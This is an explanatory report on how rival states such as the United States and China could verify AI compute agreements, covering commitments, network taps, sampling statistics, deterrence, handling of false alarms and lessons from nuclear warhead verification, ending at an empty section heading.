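# Making AI verification technology credible to rival states: who should build it and how to judge it

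## What is AI verification, and why must both sides believe it?

AI verification means checking whether companies or states that develop or use artificial intelligence follow agreed rules. It uses both equipment, such as meters and monitoring devices in data centres, and people, including inspectors, interviewers and employees who report breaches. The research is new, and much of the equipment exists only as a design or an early prototype. Researchers borrow heavily from nuclear arms control, where rival governments have worked on a similar problem for about sixty years.

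Suppose the United States and China each list some of their large data centres and promise to use the chips there only to run AI models that both governments have approved, and not to train new ones. To train a model, thousands of chips process a huge body of data for weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes in its *Summary* of verification mechanisms (2026), so a visitor who counts the servers learns little about which of the two is going on. Each government has to find out what the other's chips are computing, inside buildings that hold some of the other's most valuable secrets.

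### Why a promise is not enough

A government that keeps such a promise while its rival secretly breaks it falls behind and may be no safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, gives the example of an AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one state takes care to prevent this, it still faces the same danger from the other state's systems and has weakened its own industry. The fear of being the only one to comply can therefore prevent an agreement that both governments would prefer to have.

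The US Treasury Secretary said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), so neither has anything to check yet. More ambitious proposals depend even more on verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also of MIRI, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other.

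### One device, two opposite fears

In this report, the *inspected side* is the state or operator whose computing is being checked (called the "prover" or "host" in the technical literature). The *inspecting side* is the state or body that checks it (the "verifier" or "monitoring party"). In the example, each government is both, because American officials inspect in China and receive inspectors at home.

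Suppose a small box in a Chinese data centre records traffic between the servers and each week shows one of two results, "compliant" or "not compliant". The Americans, as the inspecting side, fear a false "compliant". Chinese engineers control the building, and they may have altered the box, fed it invented traffic, or found a flaw that its designers missed. The Chinese, as the inspected side, fear that the box contains a hidden transmitter or a hidden way to disrupt the servers, because model weights, program code and customers' data pass by it. If the box were in Virginia, the Chinese would fear a false "compliant" and the Americans would fear what the box contains.

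Easing one side's fear can worsen the other's. If only American technicians may open the box, the Americans can be fairly sure that nobody has tampered with it, but a Chinese security officer would refuse to have a sealed foreign box beside the servers. If Chinese engineers may open every box and scan its parts, they can rule out a transmitter, but the Americans then have to wonder what the engineers put back in.

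In arms control, *authentication* is how the inspecting side assures itself that the equipment is unaltered and its results are true. *Certification* is how the inspected side assures itself that the equipment is safe to admit and leaks no secrets. Baker and colleagues describe ways to do both, though they don't use these terms. For certification, the inspected side could scan the devices, take a random sample apart, watch the factory that makes them, and physically limit how much data they can send out. For authentication, the inspecting side could buy parts only from suppliers it trusts, study the design, put each device in an enclosure that shows if anyone has opened it, and examine a random sample of enclosures later. A device must pass both for the inspected side to admit it and the inspecting side to believe its results.

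The inspecting side also has secrets to protect. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example of a test for whether a model knows how to make biological weapons. The questions may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who has read them in advance can prepare a model that passes the test but defeats its purpose.

### Commitments

Much of the proposed machinery relies on a cryptographic tool called a *commitment*, a short fingerprint, or hash, that fixes what a record says without revealing it. A standard algorithm, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Even the smallest change to a file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same string.

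In the example, the operator's computers could write a log every night of which model ran, on which requests, and with what output. The operator keeps the log and hands over only its fingerprint. Three months later, the inspecting side picks a night at random, and the operator brings that night's log to a set of isolated computers, where a program recalculates the fingerprint. If anyone has changed even one digit of the log, the new fingerprint won't match the original. If a record is short and predictable, the inspecting side could guess its wording and check whether the guess produces the same fingerprint. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number to the record before calculating the fingerprint, and discloses the number only when the record is opened.

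A commitment stops the operator from changing a log later, but it does not show that the log was true when it was written, because a false log can be fingerprinted as easily as a true one. Harack proposes that the commitments come from hardware that the inspecting side has reason to trust, and that the records be examined in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. In any case, verification requires evidence of what the chips did that does not depend on the operator's word.

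### Six layers of evidence

That evidence can come from several kinds of tool:

- Features inside the AI chips can record or attest which programs ran.
- Network taps copy or fingerprint the data that passes between servers.
- Power meters and other sensors show how hard the chips worked.
- Secure evaluation environments are isolated sets of computers where confidential records can be examined and only an agreed result comes out. They also allow *recomputation*, which means running a sample of the recorded work again to see whether the declared program produces the recorded output.
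- Inspectors visit, count chips and look for tampering, and whistleblowers inside a company or ministry report what no instrument would pick up.

Baker and colleagues arrange most of this into six layers, which make a useful map.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Signed records, from the chip, of the work it did | The most direct view of the computation | The inspecting side may not trust the chip's supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
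| 2. Network taps | A sample of the data between chips or servers, to compare with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips and design them for security | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| 3. Analog sensors | Power and other physical readings, to compare with the total declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Imprecise; probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
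| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff through protected channels | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal they are |
| 5. Interviews of personnel | Contradictions or admissions in staff's answers | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| 6. National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, cyber operations | Possible without the other side's consent | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

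Secure evaluation environments have no row because they serve other layers. Taps and sensors produce raw data, and somebody has to analyse it where neither side can steal it or falsify the outcome. Baker and colleagues call these environments "trusted clusters". Inspections for undeclared data centres also have no row. The RAND group count them as a supplement because inspectors would struggle to find a site that a determined state had hidden well, or training that an operator had spread over many small sites.

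What must all these layers establish? Baker and colleagues break the task into four parts, and each has a plain meaning in the example:

1. The declared work took place as declared. If the log has the approved model answering a million requests, it was that model and no other.
2. The declared work obeys the rules. The approved model does have the properties for which the two governments approved it.
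3. The listed data centres did nothing else. Nobody trained a new model on a third of the chips and left it out of the log.
4. There are no undeclared data centres that could be used for violations.

The example covers only "certain data centres", so a secret one elsewhere would not break its wording but would defeat its purpose. Negotiators would have to decide whether to address secret data centres in the agreement or leave them to their intelligence services.

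A cheat will pick the least well guarded of the four. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at the weakest point. To use invented numbers, the inspecting side might detect a false log, a bad model or an unlogged training run nine times in ten, but a hidden data centre only two times in ten. The whole arrangement would then have about a two in ten chance of catching a violation, and better network taps would not raise it.

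Extra layers help because each one, fully built, would cover all four parts on its own. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a given violation, and failed for unrelated reasons, the violation would go undetected one time in eight. It would go undetected more often if the layers shared weaknesses, and the RAND group claims only that they are "largely independent".

None of this is ready to support a treaty. Baker and colleagues themselves judge that states could probably circumvent the three technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, since large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. That advantage may shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineers' work.

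### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy has 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not exist. Their only request was that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" with which the world could choose how fast AI systems take over AI development.

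The signatories want governments to prepare the mechanisms but do not ask anyone to change pace now, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the letter more broadly, as a call on Washington to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and the signatories did leave open which rules the tools should check and who should make them.

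In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues advised the US government to speed up the development of verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties". They recommended this even though they were unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They also advised the government to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A Chinese official who read both recommendations might reasonably question the technology's purpose.

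Two companies have begun building verification systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system for recomputation, which uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment so that a red team of specialists can try to defeat it. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and describe work in progress. Amodo also says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most. One candidate is "only inference and no training."

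There is interest on the Chinese side too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a late-November paper by Chinese and Western authors, discusses how to turn AI governance goals into concrete claims that each country could check, and how research on the tools might earn trust in both countries. Official contacts have moved more slowly. In September the two governments discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

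### Building, owning, operating and judging

People often ask whose device a proposed tool is. That question has four answers, and each can be a different party.

The *builder* designs and manufactures the tool, and has the best opportunity to hide something in it. Suppliers matter as much as the firm that sells the tool. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposes closed and exclusive groupings in the sector. Beijing would start out more suspicious of a tap assembled from those partners' parts, as Washington would of one with Chinese parts.

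The *owner* decides where units are stored, who repairs them and what happens to them after use. The *operator* runs the tool day to day and so controls when it is on and what data reach it. The *judge* reads the results and decides whether they show compliance.

In Baker and colleagues' trusted cluster, the inspecting side supplies, secures and runs the computers, so it can trust their results. The inspected side supervises the work and controls the space around the machines, including every cable and every person leaving, so it can limit what gets out. Lucid's testbed divides the roles differently. The firm runs the racks, but the red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including the bad ones. This is a sensible protection against a company judging its own work, but it would not be enough between rival states, because a government funds the red team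 and the other state's trust would depend on which government it was.

Judging compliance is also separate from punishing violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, reports apparent violations and leaves enforcement to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Some proposed AI hardware would combine the two jobs by having the chips, or the servers around them, block forbidden work. Whoever controls the approvals for such hardware could in principle shut down part of a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before any enforcement step.

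Giving one role to a trusted party does not make the other roles trustworthy. A neutral operator can run a verification device faithfully for years without noticing a transmitter that its builder put inside, and an honest judge sees only the data that the operator passes on.

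## What must a tool do before both sides will rely on it?

Governments have not yet agreed on requirements for AI verification tools, so the closest thing to a standard comes from researchers. Cankaya's 2026 working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists six practical requirements for a complete monitoring system. Baker and colleagues judged each mechanism in their six layers by its chance of detecting a violation, false alarms, confidentiality, security, setup time and cost. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses on the trade-offs states would have to accept. Eight requirements cover most of these points, and each can be paired with a test that a bad tool would fail.

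1. It detects violations that matter. A tool need not notice every stray calculation, but the parties have to settle what size of violation would hurt them. One option is a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. For the test, a red team runs the smallest forbidden job that would matter, many times and in different disguises. The tool fails if it reports "compliant" more often than the parties agreed to tolerate.

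2. It rarely raises false alarms. Each one costs an investigation and some goodwill. Operators can run only permitted work for several months, with the usual crashes, repairs and software updates, and count the alarms.

3. It reveals only what the parties agreed. Testers can plant a secret in the traffic and give skilled analysts everything the tool sends out, including the exact timing of its messages. If the analysts recover any of the secret, the tool fails. In Cankaya's design the network tap does not even send the time of day, because the last digits could carry a hidden message.

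4. It adds no new way into the data centre. Cankaya wants the equipment to be at least as secure as the building around it, against both the building's owner and the inspecting side. Simple sensors can fall short of this. Harack and colleagues note that an attacker can extract data from a chip through power readings taken a thousand times a second, though aggregated readings do not pose the same danger. A red team should take full control of the device, as a hostile manufacturer might, and try to reach the servers.

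5. Both sides can inspect it. Otherwise one of them has to trust the maker. As a test, one side secretly alters a few units and the other tries to find them. Advanced chips would probably fail, since Harack and colleagues know of no way to check the entire structure of a finished one without destroying it. Nuclear researchers, according to Cankaya, have managed to build electronics that both sides trust only when the circuits were extremely simple.

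6. It binds both sides equally. A tool that worked on Nvidia's chips but not on Huawei's would monitor American data centres more closely than Chinese ones that use Huawei's. To test for this, red teams can compare detection rates on both countries' hardware, and each government can say whether it would admit the same device, under the same rules, at home.

7. It fits existing hardware at a tolerable cost. New AI chips take years to arrive, so Cankaya wants equipment that technicians can add to installed servers within weeks or months. He expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of servers, that is $1 billion or $100 million. A trial on working racks would show the price, the downtime and any loss of speed.

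8. The parties can adapt it when the rules change. As algorithms improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so a limit that made sense one year may be too loose the next. Testers can invent a new rule after installation, such as a ban on using an approved model for fraud, and see whether the existing equipment collects enough evidence to check it.

### How many checks are enough?

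Nobody could examine every job that a large data centre runs. Suppose instead that the operator commits to a record of each job, and the inspecting side then picks some at random. If a fraction *f* of the jobs is illicit, a single check misses with probability 1 − *f*. All of *n* checks miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one illicit job is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If one job in a thousand is illicit (*f* = 0.1%) and the inspecting side checks 3,000 jobs, the chance that every check misses is 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5%. The chance of a catch is therefore about 95%. Cankaya gives results for other sample sizes:

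| Jobs checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are illicit | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the total number of jobs, so three thousand checks give as much confidence about ten billion records as about ten million. This makes sampling attractive for very large data centres. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the inspecting side checked about 11,000 of a day's requests, or one in 1.6 million, and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of them broke the rules. But 0.028% of 17 billion is still nearly five million requests a day, and whether that is tolerable depends on what someone could do with them.

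The formula rests on three assumptions, and an intelligent cheat would attack them rather than gamble on the sample.

The records must be complete, because checking them can't reveal work the operator left out. If the operator trains a forbidden model on a third of the chips and logs that work honestly, ten random checks have a 98% chance of finding it. The network taps and sensors therefore have to show that nothing is missing from the log. This calculation doesn't cover data centres that the operator never declared.

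The choice must also be random, and the operator must not know it in advance. An operator who could predict the sample would prepare only those records, so the selection comes after the commitments.

Finally, the check must recognise a violation when it examines one. If it does so only half the time, the 95% chance of detection in the example falls to 78%. If a forbidden job looks exactly like a permitted one, the chance is zero. This problem is small when checking whether a model is on an approved list, which a computer can do by comparing fingerprints, but large when checking whether someone used an approved model to plan a cyberattack, which takes judgement.

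### When does the risk of being caught deter?

Even a 95% chance of detection is useful only if it discourages cheating. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, described an opponent who cheats only if nobody is likely to notice. Cankaya applies their idea to treaties. A criminal hacker can fail a hundred times and try again. A government that wants to break an agreement while appearing to keep it can't afford to fail visibly even once. By this reasoning, cheating does not pay if

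probability of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain from cheating

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a secret training run is worth 20 to a government, and that exposure would do it 100 worth of harm through sanctions and its rival's return to unrestricted development. Any chance of detection above 20% should then deter it. Engineers can add layers to the equipment until cheating is no longer worth the risk, without having to make it impossible. Cankaya therefore considers a covert adversary far cheaper to defend against than an open one.

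The argument fails when a single success is decisive. If the secret run were worth 150 because the resulting model would give its owner a military advantage that no sanction could reverse, even certain detection would not deter it. Sampling is also likely to miss rare events. If only one request among 17 billion mattered, 3,000 checks would have about a one in six million chance of finding it.

Detection can also come too late. If a forbidden training run takes eight weeks and the inspecting side examines records every three months, it may learn of the model only after the other government has started to use it. Harack and colleagues explain that how often nuclear inspectors have to check similarly depends partly on how long a state would need to build a weapon. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most mechanisms several times faster would multiply their cost by about the same factor.

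States have tolerated different amounts of uncertainty for different weapons. According to Harack and colleagues, they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after solving verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Harack and colleagues expect that states may want strong verification for any major AI agreement because AI could have so much strategic value. Cankaya leaves open how much secret training it would take to defeat an agreement to slow AI down. Until that is known, nobody can say what fraction *f* the sampling should aim to detect.

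A government could also rehearse on a copy of the monitoring system, attacking it in private as often as it liked, and then use only a method that had worked every time. The real chance of detection might then be far below the calculated one. Cankaya acknowledges this but replies that the attacker would have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt, with a method that public red teams had not found. This argument is good as long as the layers do not share weaknesses.

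A single leak can also be decisive for the inspected side. If a rival copies a model's weights, the owner can expose and punish the theft but can't get the secret back. Cankaya therefore allows almost no leakage to the inspecting side. For the servers themselves, he thinks a little hidden communication would be tolerable if it were too slow to support useful AI work. A Chinese official could accept a 5% chance that an American violation escapes notice and still refuse a 5% chance that the monitoring equipment leaks a Chinese company's best model. The Americans could reasonably take the same position.

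### What happens after an alarm?

Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of jobs a day. If the equipment wrongly flags one permitted job in a million, a million checks a day will produce about one false alarm a day, while 3,000 checks a day would produce about one a year. More checks let the inspecting side find smaller violations, but false alarms increase in proportion to the number of checks.

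A check can fail because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, because the analysis software misread an unusual job, or because the operator cheated, and the failure alone doesn't show which. After several hundred failures that turn out to be innocent, the inspecting side's analysts will be inclined to dismiss the next one, and a government that plans to cheat can count on this.

Deterrence is weaker when an anomaly could plausibly be a malfunction, because exposure hurts a government only if others believe it cheated. In the earlier example, a government would gain 20 from a secret run and lose 100 if exposed. Suppose the equipment detects 95% of such runs, but only one detection in five leads to a finding that other states accept. The chance of an accepted finding is then 19%, so the expected loss is 19, less than the gain from cheating. Even perfect detection would raise that chance only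 to 20%, whereas a better way of explaining anomalies could raise it several times over.

If the parties treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident American assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence.

Each side can also cause faults on purpose. An operator might tolerate unreliable servers so that a real violation is hard to tell apart from the many innocent faults. The inspecting side's device might deliberately return a wrong result, and Cankaya points out that each such fault can pass one bit of secret information to the inspecting side. A strong encryption key can be as short as 256 bits, so 365 faults a year would be more than enough to send one. He proposes that the parties agree on a limit for faults and treat any excess as suspicious.

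They also need to agree, before the first alarm, on how to get from an anomaly to an explanation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses:

1. The inspecting side asks for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the site or organisation in question more closely, for instance by checking a larger sample of its jobs.
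3. The equipment releases more information than usual, or more people may see the records.
4. In extreme cases, the operator switches off some or all of the chips while the investigation continues.
5. The other parties impose a partial penalty, so that a state can't build up a serious violation out of many doubtful incidents.

Both governments have reason to want the details in writing. Beijing might suspect Washington of inventing anomalies to gain access to Chinese records, and Washington might suspect Beijing of blaming every anomaly on faulty American equipment. A deadline for each step would limit delay, and a fixed list of what the inspecting side may see at each step would limit searches for unrelated information. The parties can also rule out some excuses in advance. For example, if operators must keep every record on three separate disks, a single disk failure can't explain a missing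 record.

Evidence that someone cheated may not show who did it. A company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest obliging cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them sooner than a foreign inspector would. A government could then defend itself by pointing to its report, and would look complicit if it had stayed silent. Cankaya's design assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. That is prudent for an engineer, but a commission that began every inquiry with the same assumption would struggle to resolve disputes.

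### Requirements that conflict

The inspecting side wants evidence detailed enough to judge, while the inspected side wants to reveal as little as possible. At one extreme, the equipment releases only a "yes" or "no", which protects secrets but doesn't show inspectors the reason for a "no". At the other, it releases terabytes of data, enough to contain a large model's weights. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some customers' data.

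Secrecy can also make an innocent government look guilty, because outsiders find it hard to distinguish a legitimate secret from a hidden violation. Harack and colleagues write that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against him.

Cankaya proposes collecting a lot of information but releasing very little of it, by combining commitments with a secure evaluation environment inside the operator's own data centre. This leaves both sides better off, but the operator must protect a large store of sensitive records for as long as anyone may ask about them.

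Adaptability conflicts with inspection in a similar way. A programmable computer can apply almost any new rule, but it is harder to inspect than a device with one fixed function because it has many more places to hide something. Cankaya uses both kinds of device. The network taps copy and fingerprint traffic with fixed circuits, which have no software to alter. The programmable computers sit in the evaluation environment, where the parties can apply new tests even to old records, so a cheat would have to guess what future software might detect.

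The division confines the hard problem to one small, heavily guarded place but does not solve it. The programmable computers handle the actual weights and customers' data, and any new program could leak them. Both governments would want to approve each program before it ran, so either could block a new test it disliked. The negotiators would need to decide what happens then. The old test might stay in force, or the operator might have to stop the disputed activity until both sides approved a new test.

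*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) emphasises that human access can replace some technology that is not ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately, but any of them could be a spy. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a harsher fallback. If its technical body decides that the available methods can't give enough assurance, operators must switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is doing, but the owner loses all use of the chip while it is off.

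### Where the researchers differ

Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya all plan for a capable state determined to cheat, and all want to protect the inspected side's secrets. They differ on how much access a tool needs and whose equipment it may rely on.

| Question | Cankaya | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What activity must it cover? | Every run of a model, including forbidden uses of approved models | Small data centres as well as large ones, and even very sensitive government uses | Work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months |
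| Can it rely on security features in AI chips? | Not as the only defence; neither side should have to trust the other's processors | Yes, existing features offer one of two main approaches | Yes, as one of six layers, after much more research |
| Where should computers examine the records? | In the inspected side's data centre, on separate computers that each side trusts | In a neutral data centre that both sides have verified | In small clusters that both sides can secure |
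| What should people do? | Guard and inspect equipment, with as little manual checking as possible | States must choose between full automation and some human judgement | Provide three of the six layers |

The difference over activity matters most because it determines how much sensitive data the equipment has to capture. A limit on large training runs may not need a record of every request, since such a run occupies many chips for a long time. Cankaya wants the finer detail because totals, such as the amount of computing that went into a model, reveal little about what people use it for. He asks readers whether this is too ambitious. It probably is for a first agreement that restricts only large-scale training, but a ban on particular uses of AI would probably need the finer detail.

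Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is true, a determined cheat will evade an agreement that monitors only the biggest ones. If developers still need large concentrations of chips, the two governments could begin by monitoring far fewer sites, much less intrusively.

Researchers make different choices about processors because they disagree about what rivals can learn to trust. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and Cankaya tries to do without it by letting each side check the work on its own machines. Harack and colleagues think inspection and constant monitoring could make a shared facility acceptable. No two rival governments have yet tested either approach.

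Neither Cankaya's six requirements nor the properties by which Baker and colleagues judged their mechanisms include equal treatment. *How to Catch a GPU* considers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty concerns. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but negotiators can't set those concerns aside, because neither government wants to be the only one restricted. Either government could reject a tap that passed every laboratory test because the other side's military data centres were exempt.

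## How did nuclear rivals make measuring equipment both could accept?

A government that has promised to dismantle ten nuclear warheads could scrap ten dummies and keep the weapons. So foreign inspectors need to know that each sealed container holds a real warhead. The owner can't let them look inside, because the warhead's design is one of its most valuable secrets and because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build nuclear weapons.

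American officials faced this problem in the 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission tested ways to inspect warhead dismantlement in a programme called Cloudgap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a 1969 report that such inspections would reveal many classified details even at the lowest level of access.

A warhead is in one respect easier to check than a data centre. It stays the same from day to day, and an inspector can learn much of what they want to know from a few physical measurements. Building an instrument that both sides trust has been harder.

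### From radiation to a coloured light

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, some of which escape through a warhead's casing. The energies of the gamma rays form a spectrum, which shows the plutonium's isotopes (variants of the element with different atomic weights) and their proportions. An inspector who saw the whole spectrum would learn too much. British scientists who measured their own country's warheads found that a rival might be able to work out details of the design from the raw data, according to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010), a history from the London research centre VERTIC by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo.

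An *information barrier* lets equipment take the measurement but keeps the data from the inspectors. The Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002, developed one for plutonium. It works roughly as follows:

1. The parties agree on a few attributes and set a threshold for each. The Trilateral Initiative chose three: there is plutonium in the container, it has at most one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239 (a sign of weapons-grade material), and its mass is above an agreed minimum.
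2. Staff place the closed container next to a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter, in a shielded space.
3. A computer in the same space calculates the isotope ratio from the gamma rays, and uses both sets of readings to estimate the mass.
4. The computer compares each result with its threshold.
5. Outside, a light turns green for a pass or red for a fail. No other information comes out, and the equipment keeps no secret data once it is off.

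If the agreed minimum were 500 grams, a container with 600 grams and one with four kilograms would both produce a green light. Some instruments instead compare the reading with a template, the stored signature of a known type of warhead.

Even a single light can reveal more than intended. Tolk, of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, notes in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (2007) that a short measuring time would indicate a strong radioactive source. The inspected side also has to test the equipment for radio signals, sound and stray signals on its cables that could leak information.

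The barrier creates a problem for inspectors too. The better it protects the secret, the less evidence it leaves for checking the owner's declaration, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) note in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. Inspectors who see a green light can't tell from the light alone whether plutonium or a hidden instruction turned it on.

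### Hidden switches

Testing the instrument with samples whose contents both sides know would catch a faulty detector but not a hidden switch, which makes the equipment give false results when it receives a secret trigger. The trigger could be a radio signal, the interval between two presses of a button, the number in a container's bar code, or the container's weight. The inspected side would withhold the trigger during tests, so the equipment would work properly.

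Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, tackled this problem for equipment that Russia was to build for its plutonium store at Mayak and that American inspectors would rely on. They observed that if the inspectors could not establish that the equipment was credible, it would be far cheaper to take Russia's word for what was in the containers. Their rules leave as few places as possible to hide a switch:

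- Use minimal software. The instrument should preferably have no operating system, since a corrupted copy of Windows would be practically impossible to detect. Its program should do one job and sit in a memory chip that engineers can write only once.
- Make the layout visible. Inspectors can follow the connections on a printed circuit board by eye, whereas hand-wired circuits take hours of testing. A single-board computer is better than a laptop because inspectors can see its parts.
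- Leave no unused parts. Engineers should disable spare ports, preferably by grounding their wires, and remove spare memory or make it unusable.
- Document everything. The inspecting side should receive the source code, the tools that turn it into a working program, circuit diagrams, and a purchase history for every component. It can then build the program itself and insist on an exact match with the installed copy.
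- Select units at random for private examination, so that nobody can prepare a special clean one.

Geelhood and colleagues also considered whether to allow a screen showing detailed readings, which would greatly help testing but could expose classified data in use. They would allow one for tests if staff removed it before secret measurements and the instrument could not sense whether it was there. Otherwise, the instrument could be designed to behave differently when the screen was missing.

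These rules were meant for authentication, but they also suit the inspected side. MacArthur and colleagues reviewed 14 design principles and found only two that mattered to certification alone. A simple device with complete documentation eases both sides' fears.

### Who gets the last look?

Even when the instrument is simple, each side wants to be the last to examine it in private, because the other could alter it afterwards. The inspecting side can't wait until after the visit to take the instrument apart because, as Tolk notes, a device that has measured a secret object can no longer be randomly selected for laboratory examination.

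MacArthur and colleagues, at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, proposed a procedure that gives both sides what they need:

1. Experts from both sides design the system together.
2. The inspected side examines several identical copies and certifies them all.
3. The inspecting side picks one copy at random for the visit and one or more to take home. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
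4. The inspecting side examines the copies it took home, using any test it likes.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy together.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The inspected side has already examined every copy of the equipment, so it doesn't mind which one the inspectors choose. If it has altered some copies, it can't know whether an altered one will end up beside the warhead or in a foreign laboratory.

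Suppose there are ten copies, the inspected side has altered two, and the inspectors take four home. The chance that they take only unaltered ones is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 1/3

So the inspectors have a two in three chance of discovering the fraud. If they miss it, both altered copies are among the remaining six, and the copy they use has a one in three chance of being altered. The chance that an undetected altered copy goes into service is therefore 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

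The same calculation shows what a cheat could gain by altering more or fewer copies.

| Altered copies out of ten | Chance that examining four reveals the fraud | Chance that an altered copy goes into service undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

A cheating government's best chance of success is one in nine, and it comes with a large risk of exposure. A cautious government might alter only one of the ten copies. Its chance of success would then be 10%, however many of the other nine the inspectors examined, because it would succeed only if they chose to use the altered copy. Examining more copies would make exposure more likely, but the chance of success would fall only if there were more copies to choose from. With 50 copies, it would be 2%.

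These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every alteration and that nobody changes the chosen copy between selection and use. But that copy is in the inspected side's building, where the inspectors have to rely on seals and tamper-evident enclosures. If both sides' designers overlooked a weakness in the common design, all ten copies would have it, and comparing them with the blueprint wouldn't reveal it. Tolk also suggests buying parts anonymously so that an adversary doesn't know which shipment to alter.

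The joint test is also difficult to run. A realistic sample contains several kilograms of plutonium and would probably belong to the inspected side, which would know which sample was in the machine. Engineers could replace the sample with a generator of artificial signals, but that would not test the detectors. MacArthur and colleagues say that how to do random selection in practice is not well understood, and that it can become cumbersome and expensive if taken to extremes. They also assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed, a milder assumption than the worst case Cankaya plans for.

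### Dividing the supply

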